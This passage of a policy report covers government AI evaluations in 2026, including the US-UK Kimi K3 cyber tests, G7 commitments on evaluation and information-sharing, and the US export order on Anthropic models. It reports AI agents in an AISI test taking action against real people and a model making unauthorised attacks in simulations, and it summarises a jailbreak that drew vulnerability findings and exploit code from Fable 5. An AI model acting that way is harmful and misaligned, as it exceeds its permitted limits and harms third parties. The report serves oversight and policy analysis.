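AISI lists only one joint US-UK test among its publications from January to late October 2026, an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model, so it was not a pre-deployment test. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the assessment still came out before anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

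One of the two skills the institutes measured was turning known software weaknesses into working attacks. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, which measures how far a model gets with each of 41 weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

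In the second test, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

The Kimi report gives one set of results under both institutes' names, whereas the 2024 reports attributed each score to one institute or the other. It is also narrower than those reports, covering only cyberattacks, and the institutes ran fewer tests than usual because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They tested the American comparison models with some safeguards switched off, which suggests that they still had special access, but they did not publish a joint assessment of any of those models.

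The institutes publish unevenly when they test alone. In 2026 AISI published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. CAISI has published few assessments since the administration halted them in June. Even before that, NIST had not committed to a schedule for publishing its tests of individual developers' models, according to Doolpa (2026).

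AISI has since tested Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, without CAISI. On 8 December it reported that the new model, released in October, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The July finding that Kimi was well behind the best American models was accurate when the institutes published it, but a government that relied on it in December would have underestimated the capabilities of the models anyone could download by then.

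### What the second institute added

The o1 test provides the best evidence that a second institute is useful. In CAISI's cyber tests, o1 looked much better at hacking than the upgraded Sonnet, but in AISI's it looked slightly worse. Together, the results pointed to a narrower improvement, in cryptography.

Working together improved the methods more than the scores, which the two institutes could have produced separately and exchanged later if both had access. CAISI adapted its cyber and software tests to run on Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and both institutes used the same basic design for their agents. This removed some of the technical differences that would have made their results harder to compare. The developer also received both institutes' findings before release.

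Each institute also contributed something the other lacked. AISI had private cyber challenges, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. CAISI could call on American intelligence and health agencies. In biology, though, only the American results are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British tests confirmed them.

The 2024 tests were a weak check on accuracy. For almost every published score, only one institute ran the test, and neither repeated the other's tests to see whether it got the same result. AISI could have missed a mistake in CAISI's scoring of Cybench, for example. The safeguards tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were a stronger check, since both teams attacked the same protections and reached the same conclusion.

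### Has a joint test changed a release?

No published evidence shows that a joint test led a developer to cancel, delay or restrict a release. Anthropic and OpenAI received the 2024 findings before release, and both then released their models. The findings Anthropic received showed that both institutes could get past its model's safeguards. The institutes made no recommendation for or against release and had no power to prevent it. OpenAI decided whether to release o1 under its own rules, which allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, according to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024).

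The tests have changed what the companies release more than whether they release it. Anthropic changed its filters in response to weaknesses found before and after deployment, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some users probably received safer products as a result. The companies might have found the same weaknesses without government help, since OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards. But OpenAI credits the institutes with spotting problems it might have missed.

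A company could also have delayed a launch because of a government's findings without telling the public. It would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the institutes could not easily reveal the delay without the company's agreement.

Developers can also skip the test. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. That month, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. The institute had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them took action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor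 tests as they ran, and could resume most of its work by 1 October. By then Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for about three weeks.

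## What have the G7 states agreed as a group?

The G7 has no testing institute of its own, so its members can only agree on what their national bodies and the companies those bodies work with should do. Since 2023 they have produced a code of conduct for developers, a public reporting scheme and several statements on advanced AI. Their leaders and digital ministers met three times in 2026 to discuss the subject, but did not promise to send each other test results or to test a model together. They came closest in October, when the French chair recorded a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

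### The Hiroshima Process

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 and held the summit in Hiroshima. In a ministers' statement of 7 September, the G7 (2023) backed four projects: a report on the risks of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems, and joint work on tools and good practice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does policy research, was responsible for the report.

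The code of conduct followed on 30 October 2023 and has eleven points. The first is that developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's development, before and after release, using their own tests and independent outside ones. Another is that they should work towards sharing information about incidents with governments, other companies and researchers. The code is voluntary and addressed to companies, so the G7 governments have very little to do under it. A developer can also follow the advice on outside testing without giving a government access to its model, because the outside tester can be a private firm.

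In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's digital ministers agreed to discuss ways of checking that developers were following the code, according to Jiji Press' *G7、「広島プロセス」推進 半導体確保へ作業部会* (2024). They settled on self-reporting through the Hiroshima reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. Participating companies fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The first version covered seven subjects, including how companies identify and evaluate risks, protect their models from theft, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and what safety research they pay for.

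The framework has no auditor to check companies' answers or ask for missing details, and no penalty for misleading replies. A company might write that it hires outside experts to attack its models before release, without saying which models they attacked, how long they had or whether they succeeded. Such a report is less useful to another government's testers than even a summary score, because it can describe how a company tests without giving the results. The reports are more useful for comparing companies, because every company answers the same questions and a vague answer looks worse beside a precise one.

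Nineteen organisations published answers in the first round in April 2025, and 31 had done so for the second version by 2 October 2026, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Both totals included seven Japanese companies, so the net growth came from other countries. The number of organisations is a poor guide to how well the reports cover the most capable models, because any AI developer may take part and only a few build such models.

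For a while after the framework opened, the G7's digital ministers concentrated on the economic uses of AI. Their December declaration from Montréal (G7, 2025) covered AI for growth, quantum technologies, the digital economy and supply chains. The G7's financial cyber experts addressed the risks in a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published in October. They encouraged governments to work with companies and universities to monitor AI and deal with the cybersecurity dangers it might bring, but set no common test.

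### The ministers' declaration of May 2026

France took over the G7 presidency in 2026 and made secure AI the first of four priorities for the digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May. All seven members and the EU took part, along with invited countries including Brazil, India and Kenya, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

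In their declaration, the G7 ministers recognised that criminals or hostile states could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. These are roughly the risks that AISI and CAISI test for. The ministers said it was essential for governments to be "equipped with an understanding of advanced AI", which is the closest they came to endorsing the institutes' work. They did not mention pre-deployment testing, access to models or sharing results.

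The G7 states made one new commitment on assessing AI. They "will initiate discussions" during France's presidency to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The discussions are to include the OECD and members of the International Network of government AI institutes. They must begin before France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026, but a single meeting would fulfil the commitment.

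A risk assessment framework is the procedure a developer or government uses to decide which dangers to look for and how serious each one is, so it also differs from an evaluation. Suppose one company rates a model as high-risk once it can help a beginner carry out a cyberattack, while another waits until the model can attack without any help. The same model could then be rated "high" at one company and "medium" at the other. If the two frameworks were comparable, a government could translate between the labels without seeing any test results, but the labels would still depend on tests it had not run.

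The ministers' wording had changed since 2023. The usual phrase in the Hiroshima Process is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but in May the ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI and used "safe" mainly when writing about children online. Britain and the US had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The new wording may not matter much for testing, since the dangers the ministers listed would have counted as safety problems in 2023, but it probably made the text easier for the US to accept.

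The ministers also praised the revised Hiroshima reporting framework, calling it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' approaches to risk more consistent. They went further on two related subjects, publishing a shared vocabulary for how open an AI model is and planning more exchanges between national experts on detecting AI-generated content. The vocabulary covers models whose developers release almost everything as well as models whose developers release only part. The exchanges could help improve a free French tool that combines several detectors. Governments can share such material without needing anything from a frontier developer. The vocabulary is a useful precedent because RUSI found that the field has no agreed terms for a tester's access to a model.

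Even this cautious text took "months of negotiations", according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported that American reservations weakened the passage on the sustainability of data centres. A government with strong views about AI testing could similarly weaken a passage on evaluations.

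Two days before, the G7's national cybersecurity agencies had issued their own declaration. They wanted to promote a shared understanding of the risks "from and to" advanced AI, meaning attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems (Cybersecitalia, 2026). One of the aids they named was the G7's minimum contents for an AI "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a system. Such a list helps a buyer find out whether a system contains a compromised component, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

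### What the leaders endorsed at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session. Three days before the summit, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

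The Evian summit produced nine texts, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. The share of the leaders' commitments that dealt with digital matters fell from 47 per cent at the 2025 summit, but in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) argues that the substance more than made up for it. As evidence, Bitter writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to the sharing of data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. If that account is accurate, this would be the G7's strongest commitment on evaluations so far.

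The leaders' text does not support such a broad reading. The phrase comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), dated 17 June, which deals with people under 18. The G7 leaders wrote that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies". Bitter's quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose: "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders were discussing whether chatbots and recommendation systems harm children, not cyberattacks or biological weapons.

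The G7 leaders wrote that policymaking "benefits from" impartial evaluations, which is an opinion about evidence and obliges nobody to supply any. Two sentences later, they committed to "work together with relevant stakeholders to support this research and evaluations." They did not settle who would do the evaluations, which models they would cover or whether companies would have to cooperate. They also asked their ministers to assess progress on protecting minors by the end of the year.

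The clause could still help with wider testing indirectly, because the chatbots that teenagers use often run on frontier models. To agree on how to measure whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, for example, G7 governments would have to settle how many conversations to run, which version of the model to use and how to score the replies. Testers of other risks face the same problems. The US was also willing to sign a text on child protection. But methods for judging conversations would be little help in measuring whether a model can break into a company's network, and results on self-harm would be far less secret than results on hacking.

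The leaders addressed frontier models directly in a different text, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They made three requests there, all in a single paragraph of a long document about trade and the world economy:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, with supervisors, banks and technology companies.
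- The G7 cyber expert group is to "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices", in light of recent developments in frontier models.
- Cybersecurity agencies and other institutions in existing G7 groups are to have "further dialogue".

The second request is the nearest to an exchange of test results, but the cyber expert group doesn't test AI models. Its members are specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, and it exists to protect banks and markets. If AISI found that a new model could break into a common type of banking software, the group's British members could warn their counterparts in the other six countries, provided AISI was free to tell them. The leaders did not mention evaluations in this paragraph or specify what kind of information the group should share, and "as appropriate" leaves each government to judge.

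At Evian, the G7 leaders endorsed evaluations in a text about children and endorsed information-sharing in a separate text about finance. They did not combine the two into a plan to share evaluations of frontier models.

### The ministers' meeting of October 2026

By September some governments wanted the G7 to do more. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had spoken to G7 counterparts on 22 September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators.

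The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with the French minister for AI and digital affairs as chair. The seven members, the EU and the OECD discussed the security of AI. Five invited countries joined only for a separate discussion about minors. France then issued a chair's statement on AI security. The next day, Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation, which 春夏冬 sets out in detail.

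The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop a system. The second is misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers had already named these misuse risks in May, but loss of control is new. Their May description of how a model itself might go wrong mentioned only "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities". AISI already tests for some of the abilities involved.

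According to the statement, the ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, including before a model goes on the market. The wording closely follows the first point of the 2023 code of conduct, but it is weaker because the code asks developers to take such measures, while the ministers only discussed them. The statement also doesn't give governments a part in testing models before deployment.

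The statement goes further on information-sharing than any earlier G7 text. It records a need for G7 members to take a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks and incidents linked to frontier models. Including incidents is useful because an evaluation shows what a model might do under test conditions, while an incident report shows what one has done, such as when AI agents in one of AISI's tests took action against real people. A government can also often report an incident within its borders without special access to the model. The statement does not define an incident or set a time limit for reporting one.

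France and its partners preferred to use existing bodies for this work. The statement names the International Network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the international and European standards organisations. It also mentions G7 members' national institutions, which would include AISI and CAISI. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily, so a company could still refuse to take part.

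Relying on existing bodies suits Japan, as 春夏冬 points out. A new international body would start a contest over who designs and leads it, whereas Japan can offer the Hiroshima framework as it stands. Hisayuki Fujii, the Japanese minister at the meeting, said the Hiroshima Process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered to cooperate with the G7 and the OECD on risk assessment and information-sharing, and to spread the G7's values through the Hiroshima Friends Group of supporting countries. The drawback for testing is that the Hiroshima framework collects accounts from companies without checking them. It would need substantial changes before governments could use it to warn each other.

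### The high-level group

The members also considered how to improve coordination within the G7 itself. One option was a dedicated high-level group to connect the parts of the G7 that deal with frontier AI, including when something serious happens quickly and affects several of them at once. A footnote to the statement lists four existing channels:

| Channel | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Membership not described in the statement |
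| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | Part of the foreign ministers' work under France's presidency |

Suppose a newly released model can break into a payment system that banks in all seven countries use. The financial experts would want to know which banks are exposed, and the cybersecurity agencies would want technical details to repair the software. Diplomats might need to ask the developer's home government to restrict the model. Each set of officials has its own G7 channel, and each may learn different facts at different times. A high-level group could bring senior people from all of these channels together.

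Such a group would need reliable information. None of the four channels is specifically for AI testing institutes, which meet outside the G7 through the International Network. The statement does not give the proposed group testers, a right to see models or power over releases. The group would be much more modest than the board Solomon described a month earlier. It could quickly pass on findings that a government had decided to share, but contracts between developers and institutes would still limit the information available.

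The group remains one of several possible measures that G7 members "were able to consider", according to the translation. They did not choose among the measures, name a chair or set a date for deciding. The US takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the group's prospects depend largely on whether the US government wants it.

### Why a chair's statement carries less weight

The May declaration begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". Every government has to accept every sentence of such a text, so negotiations take months and one member's reservations can weaken a passage for everyone. Once the text is published, each government has endorsed the wording, and its partners can quote it back to that government.

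A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting. Other governments may see a draft and ask for changes, but they do not adopt the final text. If France later asked the US to share information about an incident, American officials could reply that the October wording was France's. The statement also attributes some views to the French presidency rather than the group. The presidency recognised the risks of frontier models as inherently global, while the members "discussed" and "considered". The difference between a chair's statement and a text that members adopt is political rather than legal.

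The looser form lets a chair record ideas that the seven governments would not yet sign, which may be why the text includes loss of control and the high-level group. BNN Bloomberg described global alarm about AI's dangers in the weeks before the meeting, which may also explain their inclusion. The most ambitious G7 language on frontier models so far is in the text to which the members are least committed.

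### The foreign ministers in November

The G7's foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026. Their joint declaration (G7, 2026) begins with long passages on Ukraine and the Middle East. On AI, the Turkish news site Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) reported that a declaration the ministers published in Paris warned of the technology's risks. They noted that hostile actors could use AI for cyberattacks and other crimes, and stressed the need for stronger security in how governments and companies manage it. Haberler mentions no commitment to share evaluations, but foreign ministers, who would normally handle any treaty, are at least now discussing AI's risks. Their declaration is separate from the Paris Call.

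| Text | Who adopted it | What it commits states to on evaluations | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 leaders | Nothing; asks developers to use internal and outside tests | Voluntary company reports from 2025, with 31 organisations by October 2026 |
| Digital ministers' declaration, 29 May 2026 | Ministers of the seven members and the EU | Starting discussions on making risk assessment frameworks comparable | Online ministers' meeting on 20 October, with the OECD |
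| Leaders' growth statement, 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders, with the support of Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | Nothing; asks financial cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate" | October statement listed the expert group among four channels to connect |
| Leaders' call on minors, 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders, with the support of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea | Supporting research and evaluations on minors' safety | French proposal in October for an international scientific platform on minors' online risks |
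| Chair's statement on AI security, 20 October 2026 | The French chair | Nothing; records a need to coordinate information-sharing on risks and incidents | High-level group left as an option |
| Foreign ministers' declaration, November 2026 | Foreign ministers, according to Haberler | No commitment reported; warns of misuse for cyberattacks and crime | US presidency of the G7 in 2027 |

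## What happened when the US restricted access to its models in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models. The order made no exception for Britain, America's closest partner in testing. Washington lifted it after 18 days. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them, but it reportedly dropped the request within weeks.

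### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down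 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But this was the first known use of one against a particular frontier model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

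Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

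Both provisions apply only if using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US has "exported" it to that person's home country. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but doesn't receive the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that a technology is not released just because someone could access it.

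The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, this reply is unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from the program to its source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

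### The stated reason

Anthropic complained in its statement that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration. This account is the most detailed available, but it comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale.

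Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

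Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department may have been worried about something other than how strong the safeguards were, or CAISI may have reached its view only after the order. Outsiders cannot tell because CAISI has not published its assessment.

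Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the controls. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, because this kind of letter does not need such a review. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in a decision that cut off access for all of them.

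### How access came back

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. In his letter he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions were on the list, according to DW, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The permission also covered their foreign employees, so a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a tester at AISI would still have needed a licence.

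The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick publicly confirmed the change and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the US government wider early access to models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks. Its announcement included no similar promises to Britain or any other ally.

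Ending the legal controls did not restore foreign access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over which international partners could have it. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

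### The "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 leaders met at Evian while both models were still offline. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to American models, mainly with Lutnick, who had signed the order three days earlier. The idea was to exempt selected "trusted partners" from the restrictions. Most public details come from three unnamed diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, which suggests that the plan was at an early stage. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with allies.

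Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued publicly that it was in the allies' "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, because the allies already used each other's technology and their financial systems were interconnected, according to The National (2026). President Macron raised the subject with the other leaders and with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and afterwards expected progress within weeks, according to Bitter.

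The talks produced no agreed scheme. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the think tank RUSI, found that nothing conclusive had come out of the meeting with the companies. American policy used the phrase "trusted partners" both before and after the summit. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers give the US government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also allowed release to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), but these were the American organisations on his list.

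The US government may since have tightened its control over who qualifies for access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of organisations that get their most powerful cyber models. The White House says participation is voluntary. At Evian, the Europeans had wanted a permanent arrangement for allies. If CNBC is right, European organisations instead depend on the US government approving each list.

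### The request of September

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. When the Financial Times reported this a week later, the Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official, whom Politico did not name, said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the policy was justified "because they're American companies" and applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK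 AI Security Institute tests*). No named official on either side had confirmed the request, and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment. Anthropic appeared to have complied, according to Politico. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it restricted the model to American organisations and promised to work with the government on expanding access. There is no public evidence of whether OpenAI complied.

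The evidence on which models AISI missed is clear for only one of them:

| Model | Released | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
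| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

The last two rows are based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), in which Kelly inferred from Politico's story that the request covered the models launched that week. The companies did not confirm this.

It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, but nobody has published the date of the request, and Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model came out. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release adds to the uncertainty. Either American agencies had finished with that model in time, or the policy did not apply to every new model.

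On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times carried. The closest to official confirmation came that month, when the Cabinet Office said AISI was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government. Neither government has published the terms. The US may have given up its claim to test first or only agreed to test faster.

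### Was it reasonable for the US to test first?

The American position has some merit. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in common software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and the US government has its own networks to protect. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also increases the risk of a leak. As Politico described it, the request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently exclude Britain. If American agencies finish quickly, AISI can still test the model before its public release.

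Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, expected more such decisions because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Seen that way, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

But the security argument for restricting access is weaker for AISI than for most foreign users. AISI looks for the same dangers as CAISI and has more staff and money, so making it wait could mean that a flaw threatening both countries is found later. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point about AISI's greater capacity and called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Chatham House had argued in July that restricting allied institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.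 Letting the US test first also doesn't guarantee stable access afterwards. According to Anthropic, both the US government and AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and the Commerce Department still cut off foreign users three days after the launch.

Even if the American policy is reasonable, allies have access only as long as Washington allows it. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau could restrict a company's models if the company stayed outside the voluntary system, and that developers now knew this. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes that system as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Developers therefore have good reason to comply when the White House makes a polite request. Washington has used this influence to limit access at home as well as for allies. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios'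 *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### What the memorandum was worth

The 2024 US-UK memorandum did not protect Britain's access to US models when the US restricted access by order in June 2026. Its published summary makes information-sharing subject to national laws, which include export controls, so Britain had no grounds to accuse the US of breaking the memorandum. The export rules also count organisations incorporated outside the US as foreign, and the order made no exception for an allied government's testers.

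AISI gets models through its own voluntary arrangements with developers. In September, an informal request from Washington to the developers was apparently enough to interrupt these arrangements, without the need for a law. The memorandum's published terms do not cover this situation.

Britain apparently recovered its access 17 days after Politico's report, while ENISA waited about three months for Mythos 5 and still lacked Mythos 5.1 on the day it began testing. The comparison is rough, because ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and had no record of testing Anthropic's models before release. But it suggests a close working relationship helps, even when the document behind it cannot be enforced. AISI's expertise probably helped too, since American developers use its findings to fix their products. A country without a strong testing institute would have less to offer in return for access.

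## Can tests run in different countries be compared?

Two institutes with the same access to a model can report different scores for it. In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers gave one model the same reading test, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The testers differed mainly in how they wrote their prompts. Shared results are therefore hard to use unless the institutes know how their methods differ. The institutes have studied these differences mainly through an international network of government testers.

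### The Network

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. They then renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

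The new name suits a narrower purpose. Members can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on how much risk to accept, which probably makes it easier for the US to stay in the Network. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

The Network has published results from three joint testing exercises. The exercises were meant to compare and improve testing methods, so they do not show how dangerous the newest models are.

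| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, general questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyberattack tasks | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | Several unnamed models, mostly open-weight | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; cyberattack tasks | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

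The US helped lead the first exercise and commented on the cyber analysis in the second. It did not take part in the third. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the other nine members as participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise published by October 2026.

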